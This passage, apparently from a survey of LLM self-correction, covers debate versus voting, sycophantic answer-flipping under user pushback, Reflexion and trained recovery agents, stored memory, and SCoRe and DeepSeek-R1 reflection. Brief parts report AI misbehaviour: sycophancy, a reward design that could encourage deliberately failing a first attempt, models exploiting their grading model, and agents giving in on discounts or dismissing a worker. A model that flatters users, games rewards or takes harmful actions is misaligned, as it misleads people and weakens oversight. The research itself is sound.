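Self-correction also uses more model calls than a single answer, so a fair comparison gives the alternative the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time. With six responses, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%.

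They conclude that debate works as a kind of vote in which the models, rather than a count, decide the winning answer. This would explain why debate improves little on counting answers. It may even do worse, because a persuasive wrong answer can sway the other copies, which can't happen when they answer independently.

Having one model revise its own draft compares even less well with voting. GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% after one round of the three-step procedure, which took three calls, while a vote over three answers from a slightly older version of the model scored 82.5%.

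### What a bare challenge does

In an ordinary conversation, a request to reconsider usually comes from a user who doubts the answer. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Are You Sure?* with their FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, such as recognising logical fallacies, and then faced one of five challenges, none of which pointed to a specific fault. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

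All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, yet all ten lost accuracy. GPT-4 changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. But about 88% of its answers had been right, so out of every 100 answers it changed roughly 9 right ones and only 3.5 wrong ones. Even if all 3.5 had become right, accuracy would have fallen by more than five points, and it actually fell by 6.4.

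The wording of the challenge made a large difference. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on average after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by about 23 after "I don't think so, are you sure?" In the second challenge, the user expresses disagreement, and models tend to side with users even when the users are wrong, which is known as sycophancy. Laban and colleagues reduced the drop in one small model from 9.5 to 3.8 points by training it on conversations in which it should change its answer only half the time.

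Newer models differ widely in how being challenged affects their accuracy. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, report that GPT-5.2 fell from 133 to 67 right answers out of 200 after being challenged, while another model rose from 169 to 174. Two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) abandoned about 42% of their right answers under pushback and corrected about 13% of their wrong ones. At those rates, pushback lowers a model's accuracy if more than about 24% of its initial answers are right.

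*Who Flips?* (2026) found that seven frontier models differed widely in how often counterarguments made them give up right answers, even when their accuracy was similar. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models in about 760,000 replays, each compared with a control that left out the challenge. Some challenges asserted the opposite answer and others only expressed doubt, and a model's rank on one kind hardly predicted its rank on the other. One model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without writing out any reasoning. An agent like Claudius, which customers challenge all day, could therefore keep its answer when a customer expresses doubt but give it up when a customer asserts the opposite.

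### Tasks on which revision helps

In June 2026, Stav and colleagues reported much better results for unaided revision. They tested five models on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after one revision.

| Model | SAT | Reasoning, open answers | Reasoning, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
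|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The gains on SAT fit the idea that revision works when a model can check its answer. Claude Haiku corrected 74% of its wrong answers there and kept all of its right ones. Its accuracy also rose on Humanity's Last Exam, but there it seems to have been guessing again more than finding errors. It corrected only 12% of its wrong answers and changed 77% of its right ones to wrong ones. Accuracy rose only because so few of its original answers were right.

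Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 23 kinds of reasoning question by how easy the answers were to check and how much reasoning the questions required. Revision tended to help more on questions rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on those rated as needing more reasoning (0.54). After revision, accuracy rose by an average of 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations.

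The size of these gains is less certain than their direction. The SAT review prompt included an instruction to check each clause one by one, which the first prompt lacked, so some of the improvement may come from better instructions, as in the concept-writing experiment. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote that used the same number of calls.

Revision had mixed results in games. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Gemini Pro's score rose from 1.89 to 2.07 with revision, but Claude Haiku's fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Haiku revised almost indiscriminately, replacing its clue in 98.7% of turns.

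### Whether a revision is more than a second attempt

A revised answer may be nothing more than another attempt at the question. In July 2026, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested this by comparing revisions with fresh answers that the same model gave without seeing its draft. They ran Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ten times on each of three tasks:

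- choosing which of four lines of reasoning led to a given answer to a mathematics question
- guessing the score, from 1 to 10, that went with a film review
- answering questions about the order of events

On the mathematics task, four models showed no significant difference between revising and answering afresh, and Claude 3.5 did slightly worse with revision, at 80.9% compared with 82.9%. On the film reviews, revision increased the mean squared error of all five models, by 8% to 29%. Revision did give one significant gain, on the order of events, where Claude 3.5 scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% without, although Tao and colleagues write that it never gave one.

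Human annotators who received the same instructions did improve. Their average accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 83% to 88%, and their mean squared error on the film reviews fell from 2.43 to 2.00. They changed fewer answers than the models did, and more of their changes were improvements. GPT-5.2, a newer model that Tao and colleagues tested separately, fell from 84.2% to 83.1% on the mathematics task.

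To find out where revision fails, Tao and colleagues first looked at which answers the models changed. On the mathematics task, models revised wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. The researchers take this as evidence that models can detect their errors, but models that simply answered each question again, without detecting any errors, would produce roughly the same range. A model that answers every question twice should go from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. If it is right 75% of the time, it has three times as many right answers as wrong ones, so it will change a given wrong answer at least three times as often as a given right one. At DeepSeek-R1's accuracy of about 95%, the ratio is at least 18.

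The models then received feedback on whether each answer was right or wrong, but were not given the correct answer. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix 33.3% of its errors.

| Model | Wrong answers fixed when told they were wrong |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% |

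Only two models clearly beat guessing. Accuracy was still 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with unaided revision for all five, and much of the gain came from leaving right answers unchanged. The models kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were right. Telling a model that its answer is wrong evidently does not guarantee a better one, although PaLM 2 corrected some of its errors when Tyen and colleagues showed it the faulty step.

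Revision without outside information can sometimes reduce a model's uncertainty about the right answer, although Tao and colleagues argue that it cannot. A SAT formula already contains everything needed to solve it, but the model lacks computation, which a second pass can supply. The large gains on SAT are hard to explain otherwise. Their argument is more convincing for film ratings, where a second reading offers little to compute.

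The prompt was also partly responsible for the lost accuracy. It presented the draft as another annotator's answer and asked the model to agree or disagree. When a different prompt told the models to change a film rating only if they found a specific error, they revised much less, and accuracy still fell, but by less. Presenting the draft as someone else's work should have helped with the self-correction blind spot, but here it was not enough to improve accuracy.

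If a revision is a fresh draw from the same distribution as the draft, the final answers will vary between runs as much as the drafts did. Combining several draws can reduce this variation.

### Choosing which answers to revise

Accepting every revision often does harm, so a developer might revise only the answers likely to benefit. Zhang studied this approach in 29 openly available models. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from given correlations.

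In a comparison of 11 models on BoolQ, five prompts, ranging from urging the model to keep its answer to urging it to switch, all lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, while stronger encouragement to switch made more correct answers wrong than it fixed.

Zhang also trained small classifiers, called gates, to decide from the first answer whether to revise it. The gates used signals such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the right format. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the answers the gate selected raised it to 86.0%. A gate can also block useful changes. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with its gate, accuracy stayed at 56.1%.

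Some of these gains should be read with caution. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but a starting score that low on school mathematics probably reflects a poor first prompt or badly formatted answers more than the model's ability. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every gate was tested on questions separate from those used to build it. A gate also needs training examples with known right answers, which are hard to get for decisions like Claudius's discounts.

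## Agents that recover from failure with outside feedback

A model checking a single answer has only its own judgment to rely on, but an agent also sees the results of its actions, such as a program that fails to compile, a search that returns nothing, or a customer who complains. This feedback may show only that something failed, so the agent still has to work out why and what to do instead. Most of the models that *CRITICTOOL* (2025) examined struggled to recover when a tool call went wrong.

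### Reflexion step by step

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, proposed the best-known early method for learning from failed attempts without changing the model's weights. It runs as a loop:

1. The actor, a language model working as an agent, attempts the task.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a success or a failure. It can be a comparison with the right answer, a hand-written rule, a set of software tests or another call to a language model.
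3. After a failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt, the score and any earlier reflections. It then writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do next time.
4. The program stores this reflection in a memory that usually holds only the last one to three, so that they fit into the model's context.
5. The environment returns to its starting state, and the actor tries again with the reflections in its prompt.

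The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of tries.

One of the test tasks comes from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores that an agent carries out through text commands. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried unsuccessfully to switch the lamp on from there. In its reflection it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went to desk 1, again took the mug first, switched on the lamp and succeeded, so the order didn't matter. The note about the lamp's location probably helped, which suggests that a reflection can be useful even if its diagnosis is wrong.

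ALFWorld signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has failed, so Shinn and colleagues counted an attempt as failed if the agent repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions. With reflections, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 rounds of retrying.

Reflexion did not help with every task or model. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent improved so little on 100 shopping requests that Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts. They suggest that these tasks needed more varied exploration than the reflections prompted. StarChat-beta, a weaker model, solved 26% of a set of Python problems with or without Reflexion.

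### What the written reflection adds

Reflexion gives the agent a success signal, extra attempts and written advice. In the ALFWorld experiment, the comparison agent restarted under the same rule but wrote no reflections, which isolates the effect of the advice. The comparison agent stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts, and Reflexion finished 22 percentage points ahead. Some of that advantage may come from facts carried over from the failed attempt, such as where a lamp was, which a list of places already searched could also have supplied.

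On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, so the agent never had to decide when to stop. The early self-correction experiments with oracle labels worked the same way. Given the relevant passages, the model answered 61% of 100 questions correctly, and Reflexion added 14 points. Retrying without any record of the failure solved none of the remaining questions. Showing the model its last attempt helped, and adding a written reflection raised accuracy by another 8 points.

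The clearest separation comes from 50 hard Rust programming problems, for which the agent wrote its own tests and had no access to the right answers.

| | No written reflection | Written reflection |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60% | 52% |
| Tests | 60% | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was right, so it kept editing and broke working code. With tests but no reflection, it saw the errors but failed to fix them. Tests and reflection helped only in combination. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, though, so the experiment is better evidence for the pattern than for the exact figures.

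The quality of the tests also matters. Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, another set. Of the programs that passed the agent's own tests, only 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. The agent stops revising once a program passes, so it doesn't fix these errors. The tests also raised false alarms: 40% of the programs that failed them on HumanEval were correct, as were 59% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues consider false alarms less harmful because the agent may notice that a test is faulty and leave its program alone.

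In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) had nine models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and then, with different kinds of help, retry the ones they got wrong. Telling a model only that its answer was wrong improved scores significantly. Explanations and step-by-step instructions improved them more, but the models had written these after seeing the right answer. Renze and Guven blanked out the answer's letter and wording in this text, but a worked explanation can still reveal which answer is right.

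As with oracle labels, the models could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Under Renze and Guven's statistical test, 11 corrected answers out of 1,000 were enough to reach the significance level they report (*p* < 0.001). A model that had made a few dozen mistakes could correct that many by guessing among the remaining options. The result therefore shows the value of knowing which answers are wrong more clearly than the value of reflecting on them.

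### Self-Refine, CRITIC and later tests

Two other methods from 2023 get their feedback from different sources than Reflexion does. Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues used in their concept-writing experiment, is intrinsic self-correction with no memory of earlier attempts. In CRITIC, by Gou and colleagues, the model checks its draft with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, then uses the results to revise it.

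Researchers now use all three methods mainly as baselines for newer ones. CRITIC made little difference when Li and Cai (2026) tested it on two sets of tool-use tasks in *ReflectPO*. It raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 33.2 to 34.3 and lowered the larger Qwen3-8B's from 39.6 to 38.6.

Reflection without an outside signal also did poorly on a more open-ended task. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (*Illusions of reflection*, 2025) asked eight leading models of the time to write scientific test items under a set of rules, then criticise and revise them. The first attempts contained about one valid item on average, and revision brought only modest gains. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others. Weatherhead and colleagues argue that tasks with clear right answers had made reflection look more effective than it is.

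### How errors build up in long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *pᵗ*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate the longest task that the agent completes with probability *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

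For a success rate of 50%, *H* is about 69 steps at a step accuracy of 99% and about 693 steps at 99.9%. Self-correction can also increase *H* by raising effective step accuracy. If the agent with 99% accuracy repairs half its mistakes before they affect anything and spoils no correct steps, its effective accuracy is 99.5% and it can manage tasks of about 138 steps.

Real models do worse than this formula suggests because their accuracy falls over the course of a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

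The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, so size largely solved the problem of length, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

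Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from training models to predict likely text. After a record full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. The agent's new answers then resemble its old ones, and this consistency makes it less accurate.

Reasoning models avoided the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Asking ordinary models for a chain of thought did not prevent the effect. Reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to favor correct results over likely continuations. The software also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer to earlier answers.

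Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model could therefore score perfectly from turn 2 onwards while carrying an error from turn 1 to the end, so these scores do not show that the reasoning models repaired old mistakes.

Telling Gemma 3 models to check their previous total at every turn improved accuracy at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy then collapsed sooner than without them. The same instruction hardly helped Qwen3 reasoning models, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing models only their most recent turns worked better. That suits a running total, where only the latest figure matters, but it would make an agent forget a promise from last week that it needs to remember.

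Reflexion deals with self-conditioning in a similar way, since it starts each attempt afresh and keeps only a short summary of the failed one. This might help with many agent failures. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. In one failed run, an online shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough estimates, because people can often disagree about which step in such a run was wrong.

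### Agents trained to recover

Li and Cai measured how often an agent recovers from its mistakes without special training. They ran Qwen3-8B on tool-use tasks and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, mark each mistaken step and decide whether the agent later corrected it. About 84% of the runs contained a mistake, and the agent corrected all of its mistakes in only 14% of those. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service conversations, the figure was 3%.

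Li and Cai cite ReflecTool-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Liu, Xiao and colleagues, as evidence that agents are worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors from outside. This fits the blind spot Tsui found in single answers. An agent that has only practised with failing tools may therefore learn to handle a timeout but still overlook a wrong price it entered itself.

*Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) describes an early training method that focused on failed tool calls. The researchers introduced errors into correct calls, had the model diagnose the error and propose a new call, and rewarded it for choosing the right tool and settings. Several projects in 2026 extended this kind of training to whole tasks, each with a different learning signal.

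For *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) first collected real tool failures. Of 177,700 tool responses, 24,510 were errors, or about one in seven. The researchers introduced similar errors into simulated environments, compared successful and failed runs of the same task, and had a model turn the differences into recovery rules. The agent then practised with a rule in its prompt. If a program confirmed that a run had succeeded, the researchers removed the rule and trained the agent on what it had done. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the agent received a reward for completing the task and a second signal that favoured words it would have given a higher probability with the rule in its prompt.

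ReflectPO also rewards the agent for completing the task, but it gets its hints differently. Li and Cai looked for points where two runs of the same task diverged and ended differently, or where a run began to loop. A stronger model wrote a hint for each point, and the agent continued from a saved state with the hint. Li and Cai credited the agent's new actions according to how much better the new run ended than the old one. They removed the hint before updating the agent's model.

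*LOONGREFLECT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that searches for evidence to answer questions. The agent can pause to list what it has verified and what is missing, or it can backtrack, which deletes an unpromising line of search from its context and leaves a short lesson. It learns partly from whether its final answer is right and partly from a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the model. The teacher receives hints based on the whole run, including abandoned searches, but with the final answer hidden.

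Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AREX-2*, trained their agent on long runs in which another agent improved a program or a machine-learning system over many rounds. They selected whole runs by final score and kept the failed rounds. Their agent saw the failures as context but learned to imitate only the decisions that made progress. Such examples address the shortage of corrections that Tsui found in ordinary training data.

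All four agents improved on the models they started from. The scores in different rows are not comparable because the tasks differ.

| Agent | Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Reflex | Five sets of tool-use tasks | 40.2 | 58.6 |
| ReflectPO | Two sets of tool-use tasks | 39.6 | 45.4 |
| LoongReflect | Seven sets of search questions | 30.3 | 46.2 |
| AREX-2 | Machine-learning competitions | 68.2 | 81.8 |

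On VitaBench, a set of everyday tasks such as arranging deliveries and travel, the same model scored 11.4% on its own, 6.8% with Reflexion and 17.5% with Agent-Reflex training. Because Reflexion lowered the model's score, comparing the two methods directly overstates the benefit of the training. Reflexion raised the model's average on each of the other four sets of tasks, for example from 26.2% to 34.5% on τ²-Bench. Dong and colleagues note that a model reviewing its own failure seldom challenges a tool result that looks valid but is wrong, which could explain the lower score on VitaBench.

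Training made Agent-Reflex better at its tasks, but its score on τ²-Bench still fell from 62.1% to 38.4% when its tools returned errors. It kept 62% of its original score, compared with 54% for the untrained model and about 75% for GPT-5.2.

Agents can score higher by making fewer mistakes as well as by recovering from them better, and a large part of ReflectPO's benefit came from fewer mistakes. Of its 5.7-point gain, standard reinforcement learning accounts for 1.7 points, a finer method of assigning credit to individual actions for 1.9, and practice at recovering for 2.1. Compared with standard reinforcement learning, ReflectPO raised the share of faulty runs that the agent repaired completely by only 2.7 percentage points.

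LoongReflect's average score fell from 46.2 to 33.1 when it could not backtrack from a bad search, to 30.8 without the reflection step, and to 40.5 without the teacher's signal. Self-conditioning would explain why backtracking helps so much, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this directly.

Before training, AREX-2's model won a medal in 28.8% of the competitions without written advice or extra rounds, and in 68.2% with them. Training added another 13.6 points. Qian and colleagues also tested the agent on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, where nobody told it whether its answers were right. Its accuracy rose from 64.8% with an average of 47 model calls per question to 84.0% with 143. The agent kept finding new pages, so it was still recovering with outside information, but the result shows that an agent can make good use of feedback that doesn't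 reveal whether its answers are right.

### Keeping a correction after the task ends

A correction that exists only in an agent's context disappears when the session ends or the software trims that text. To last longer, it has to be stored in the model's weights, the surrounding software or a memory that later sessions can read.

Training puts a general habit into the weights, but it needs many examples and a developer to run it, so it is poorly suited to recording a single decision, such as one shop's abolition of discount codes. Software can enforce a decision like that more simply. If Claudius's employers had removed discounts from the checkout, the agent could not have restored them when customers asked, and the shop's prices would have been consistent even if the agent's behavior wasn't.

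Written memory is more flexible, but the agent has to find the right note, recognise that it applies and give it enough weight. Reflexion largely avoids these difficulties by using its notes only to retry the same task. ExpeL, a later method, retrieves lessons from other tasks, and these lessons may fit the current task less well. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, ExpeL raised Qwen3-8B's score on τ²-Bench from 26.2% to 33.6% but lowered the model's overall average from 40.2% to 37.9%.

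*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and finds much more research on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or withdrawing it. An old summary can override fresh evidence because the retrieval system ranks it higher, and an agent may repeat a procedure that once worked even though it no longer fits the situation.

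Ding and colleagues therefore recommend asking where a stored item came from, when it applies, whether anyone may change it and what it authorises the agent to do. Claudius's announcement about discount codes could have been stored as a record of a conversation or as a rule. A useful note would have recorded that the rule applied to every customer, why it existed and who could lift it. The model might still have given in, but it would have had to break an explicit rule.

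### When the stored lesson is false

Memory can preserve mistakes as well as corrections, so an agent may consistently follow a false lesson. Suppose a shopkeeping agent wrongly concludes that customers buy only when they get a discount. It offers everyone a discount, most of them buy, and each sale seems to confirm the lesson. Because the agent no longer offers anything at full price, it never sees the evidence that would prove it wrong.

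In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) tested Qwen3-8B in a Reflexion-style loop on 100 HotpotQA questions that it had failed on its first attempt. In one version, the model wrote its reflections freely. In the other, the software forced it to choose one of five causes for each failure and write a rule for avoiding it.

In the forced version, the first diagnosis was a problem with the answer's format in 96 of 100 cases. The program stored this diagnosis and gave it to the agent for its next attempt. In 58 cases, the agent then repeated the same formatting error on every attempt. By the end, it had answered 38% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% when it reflected freely. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059).

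Some of those diagnoses may have been correct. Zhou describes the evaluator in one place as a model that judged the meaning of the answers, and in another as a program that rejected any answer whose text did not match exactly. If it was the program, formatting did cause some of the failures. In at least one case, though, the agent wrongly blamed the format twice before recognising that it had been looking in the wrong place, and then found the answer.

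Outside feedback alone does not prevent this. The agent in Zhou's experiment correctly learned that it had failed, but it did not learn why from the feedback. An agent could keep the evidence with each lesson so that the lesson can be checked later, and a shopkeeping agent could occasionally offer the full price to see what happens. Both methods have drawbacks, and an agent that keeps reconsidering its lessons may also discard good ones.

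### Actions that cannot be undone

Much of the success of these methods depends on returning the environment to an earlier state, which isn't possible in a real shop. Reflexion resets the environment after each failure, putting objects such as a mug back where they started. During training, Agent-Reflex and ReflectPO restore a saved state and let the agent continue from there.

Some mistakes are easy to reverse. In one of Li and Cai's examples, a user wanted a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. The agent converted the amount to $2,857.14 but set the limit at $20,000. It then noticed that it had used the wrong currency and set the limit again. If someone had spent the money before then, changing the limit would not have recovered it.

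LoongReflect's backtracking reverses even less, because it changes only what the agent sees. This is harmless when the abandoned branch contains only searches. If the agent had sent a payment in that branch, deleting the branch would not reverse the payment and might remove the record of it, so the agent could pay twice. Ding and colleagues describe the ability to roll back stored information and its effects as the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed. Sinha and colleagues regard self-correction as promising for long tasks in which mistakes are acceptable and easy to undo.

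When an agent can't undo an action, the most informative feedback comes too late. For example, it learns how a worker responds to a dismissal only after dismissing them. Before acting, it has to rely on its own review, a simulated trial run, or a check by a person or another program. Luna, the AI store manager that dismissed a worker for lateness, could reverse a bad price the next morning, but it could not undo a wrongful dismissal with an apology and a new contract.

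## Reasoning models that revise while they think

An agent can avoid some irreversible mistakes by revising its plan before it acts. A reasoning model can do this without a separate request to review its work. In its chain of thought, it can try an approach, detect a problem and start again before answering. Experiments in 2024 and 2025 showed that training can produce this behavior. Later research suggests that most of the visible revision changes the result very little.

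### How rewards for right answers can teach backtracking

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to backtrack without showing it any examples of backtracking. The model attempts the same problem many times, and a program compares each final answer with the known right one. Training then makes the successful chains of thought more probable and the others less probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, gives each attempt the score

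*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, it scores about +3.9, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

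The score applies to every word of an attempt. Suppose the only successful attempt began with a false start, after which the model wrote "wait", went back and found the right method. Training makes that whole sequence more probable, including the false start. But the false start also occurs in failed attempts, where training makes it less probable, while the recovery occurs mostly in successful ones. Over many problems, training should therefore reinforce recovering more than starting badly.

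### SCoRe and the reward for improvement

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, a method developed at Google DeepMind to train self-correction as a skill in its own right. The model answers a problem, reads an instruction that its solution might contain an error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

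They first tried the simpler method of collecting corrections and training the model to imitate them. The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
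| The same, with examples of keeping a right answer | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, with examples of keeping a right answer | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Imitation failed for two reasons. Training on a fixed collection of mistakes made the model better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting the new ones it made as training changed it, a problem Kumar and colleagues call distribution shift. The model also tended to learn to repeat its first answer as the safest choice, which they call behaviour collapse. In the fifth row of the table, revision corrected no wrong answers and made no right answers wrong.

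Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids distribution shift, because the model always practises on its own latest mistakes, but it collapsed in the same way. On the training problems, a model can earn the same full reward for its second attempt whether it learns to correct itself or learns to get the first attempt right and repeat it.

SCoRe therefore trains the model in two stages. In the first stage, the model earns a reward only for a right second attempt, and a penalty keeps its first attempts close to what the untrained model would have written. Since the model can't improve its first answer much, it has to learn to change it. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus of

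α × (*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the two attempts and α is a constant, ideally larger than 1. If α is 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns a bonus of 2, and turning a right answer into a wrong one costs 2.

The total reward over both attempts is 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, but only 2 for two right answers, so a model could in principle gain by failing the first attempt on purpose. There was no sign of this on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus. Second-attempt accuracy fell from 64.4% to 62.6% without the bonus, and to 61.4% without the first stage.

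Revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The chance of spoiling a right answer fell from 30% to about 2%, while the chance of fixing a wrong one rose from about 10% to 14.5%. At those rates, revision does harm when accuracy before revision is above about 24% for the untrained model and 86% for the trained one. In programming, by contrast, the improvement came mostly from repairing more faulty programs, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gained 12.2 points from revision after training, compared with 3.0 before.

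SCoRe also did well against majority voting, which had beaten prompted revision in Huang and colleagues' experiments. With 32 solutions per problem, a vote over independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Using 16 for first attempts and 16 for corrections raised it by 10.5 points.

### Reflection in DeepSeek-R1

Four months after SCoRe, DeepSeek reported that a model could learn to revise within a single answer, with no second prompt and no bonus for improvement. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO without first showing it worked examples. DeepSeek rewarded it only for right answers and for following a set format. DeepSeek graded its reasoning tasks with fixed rules instead of another model, because a model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of the model grading it.

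During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote among several of its answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start. In one example, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through an equation, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and went back over its steps.

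The word counts are weak evidence that reflection caused the gains, because longer answers contain more of most words. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and accuracy and length both jumped. The higher limit may therefore explain part of the improvement.

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek added readable examples and further training for the released model, R1. It also trained smaller models to imitate R1's output, and researchers have since used several of them to study what reflection does.

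### How often reflection changes the answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight openly available reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 chains of thought from each model. A language model marked every line that gave a possible final answer, and people who checked a sample agreed with 94% of the marks. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

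More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, even though they made more mistakes on the hard ones.

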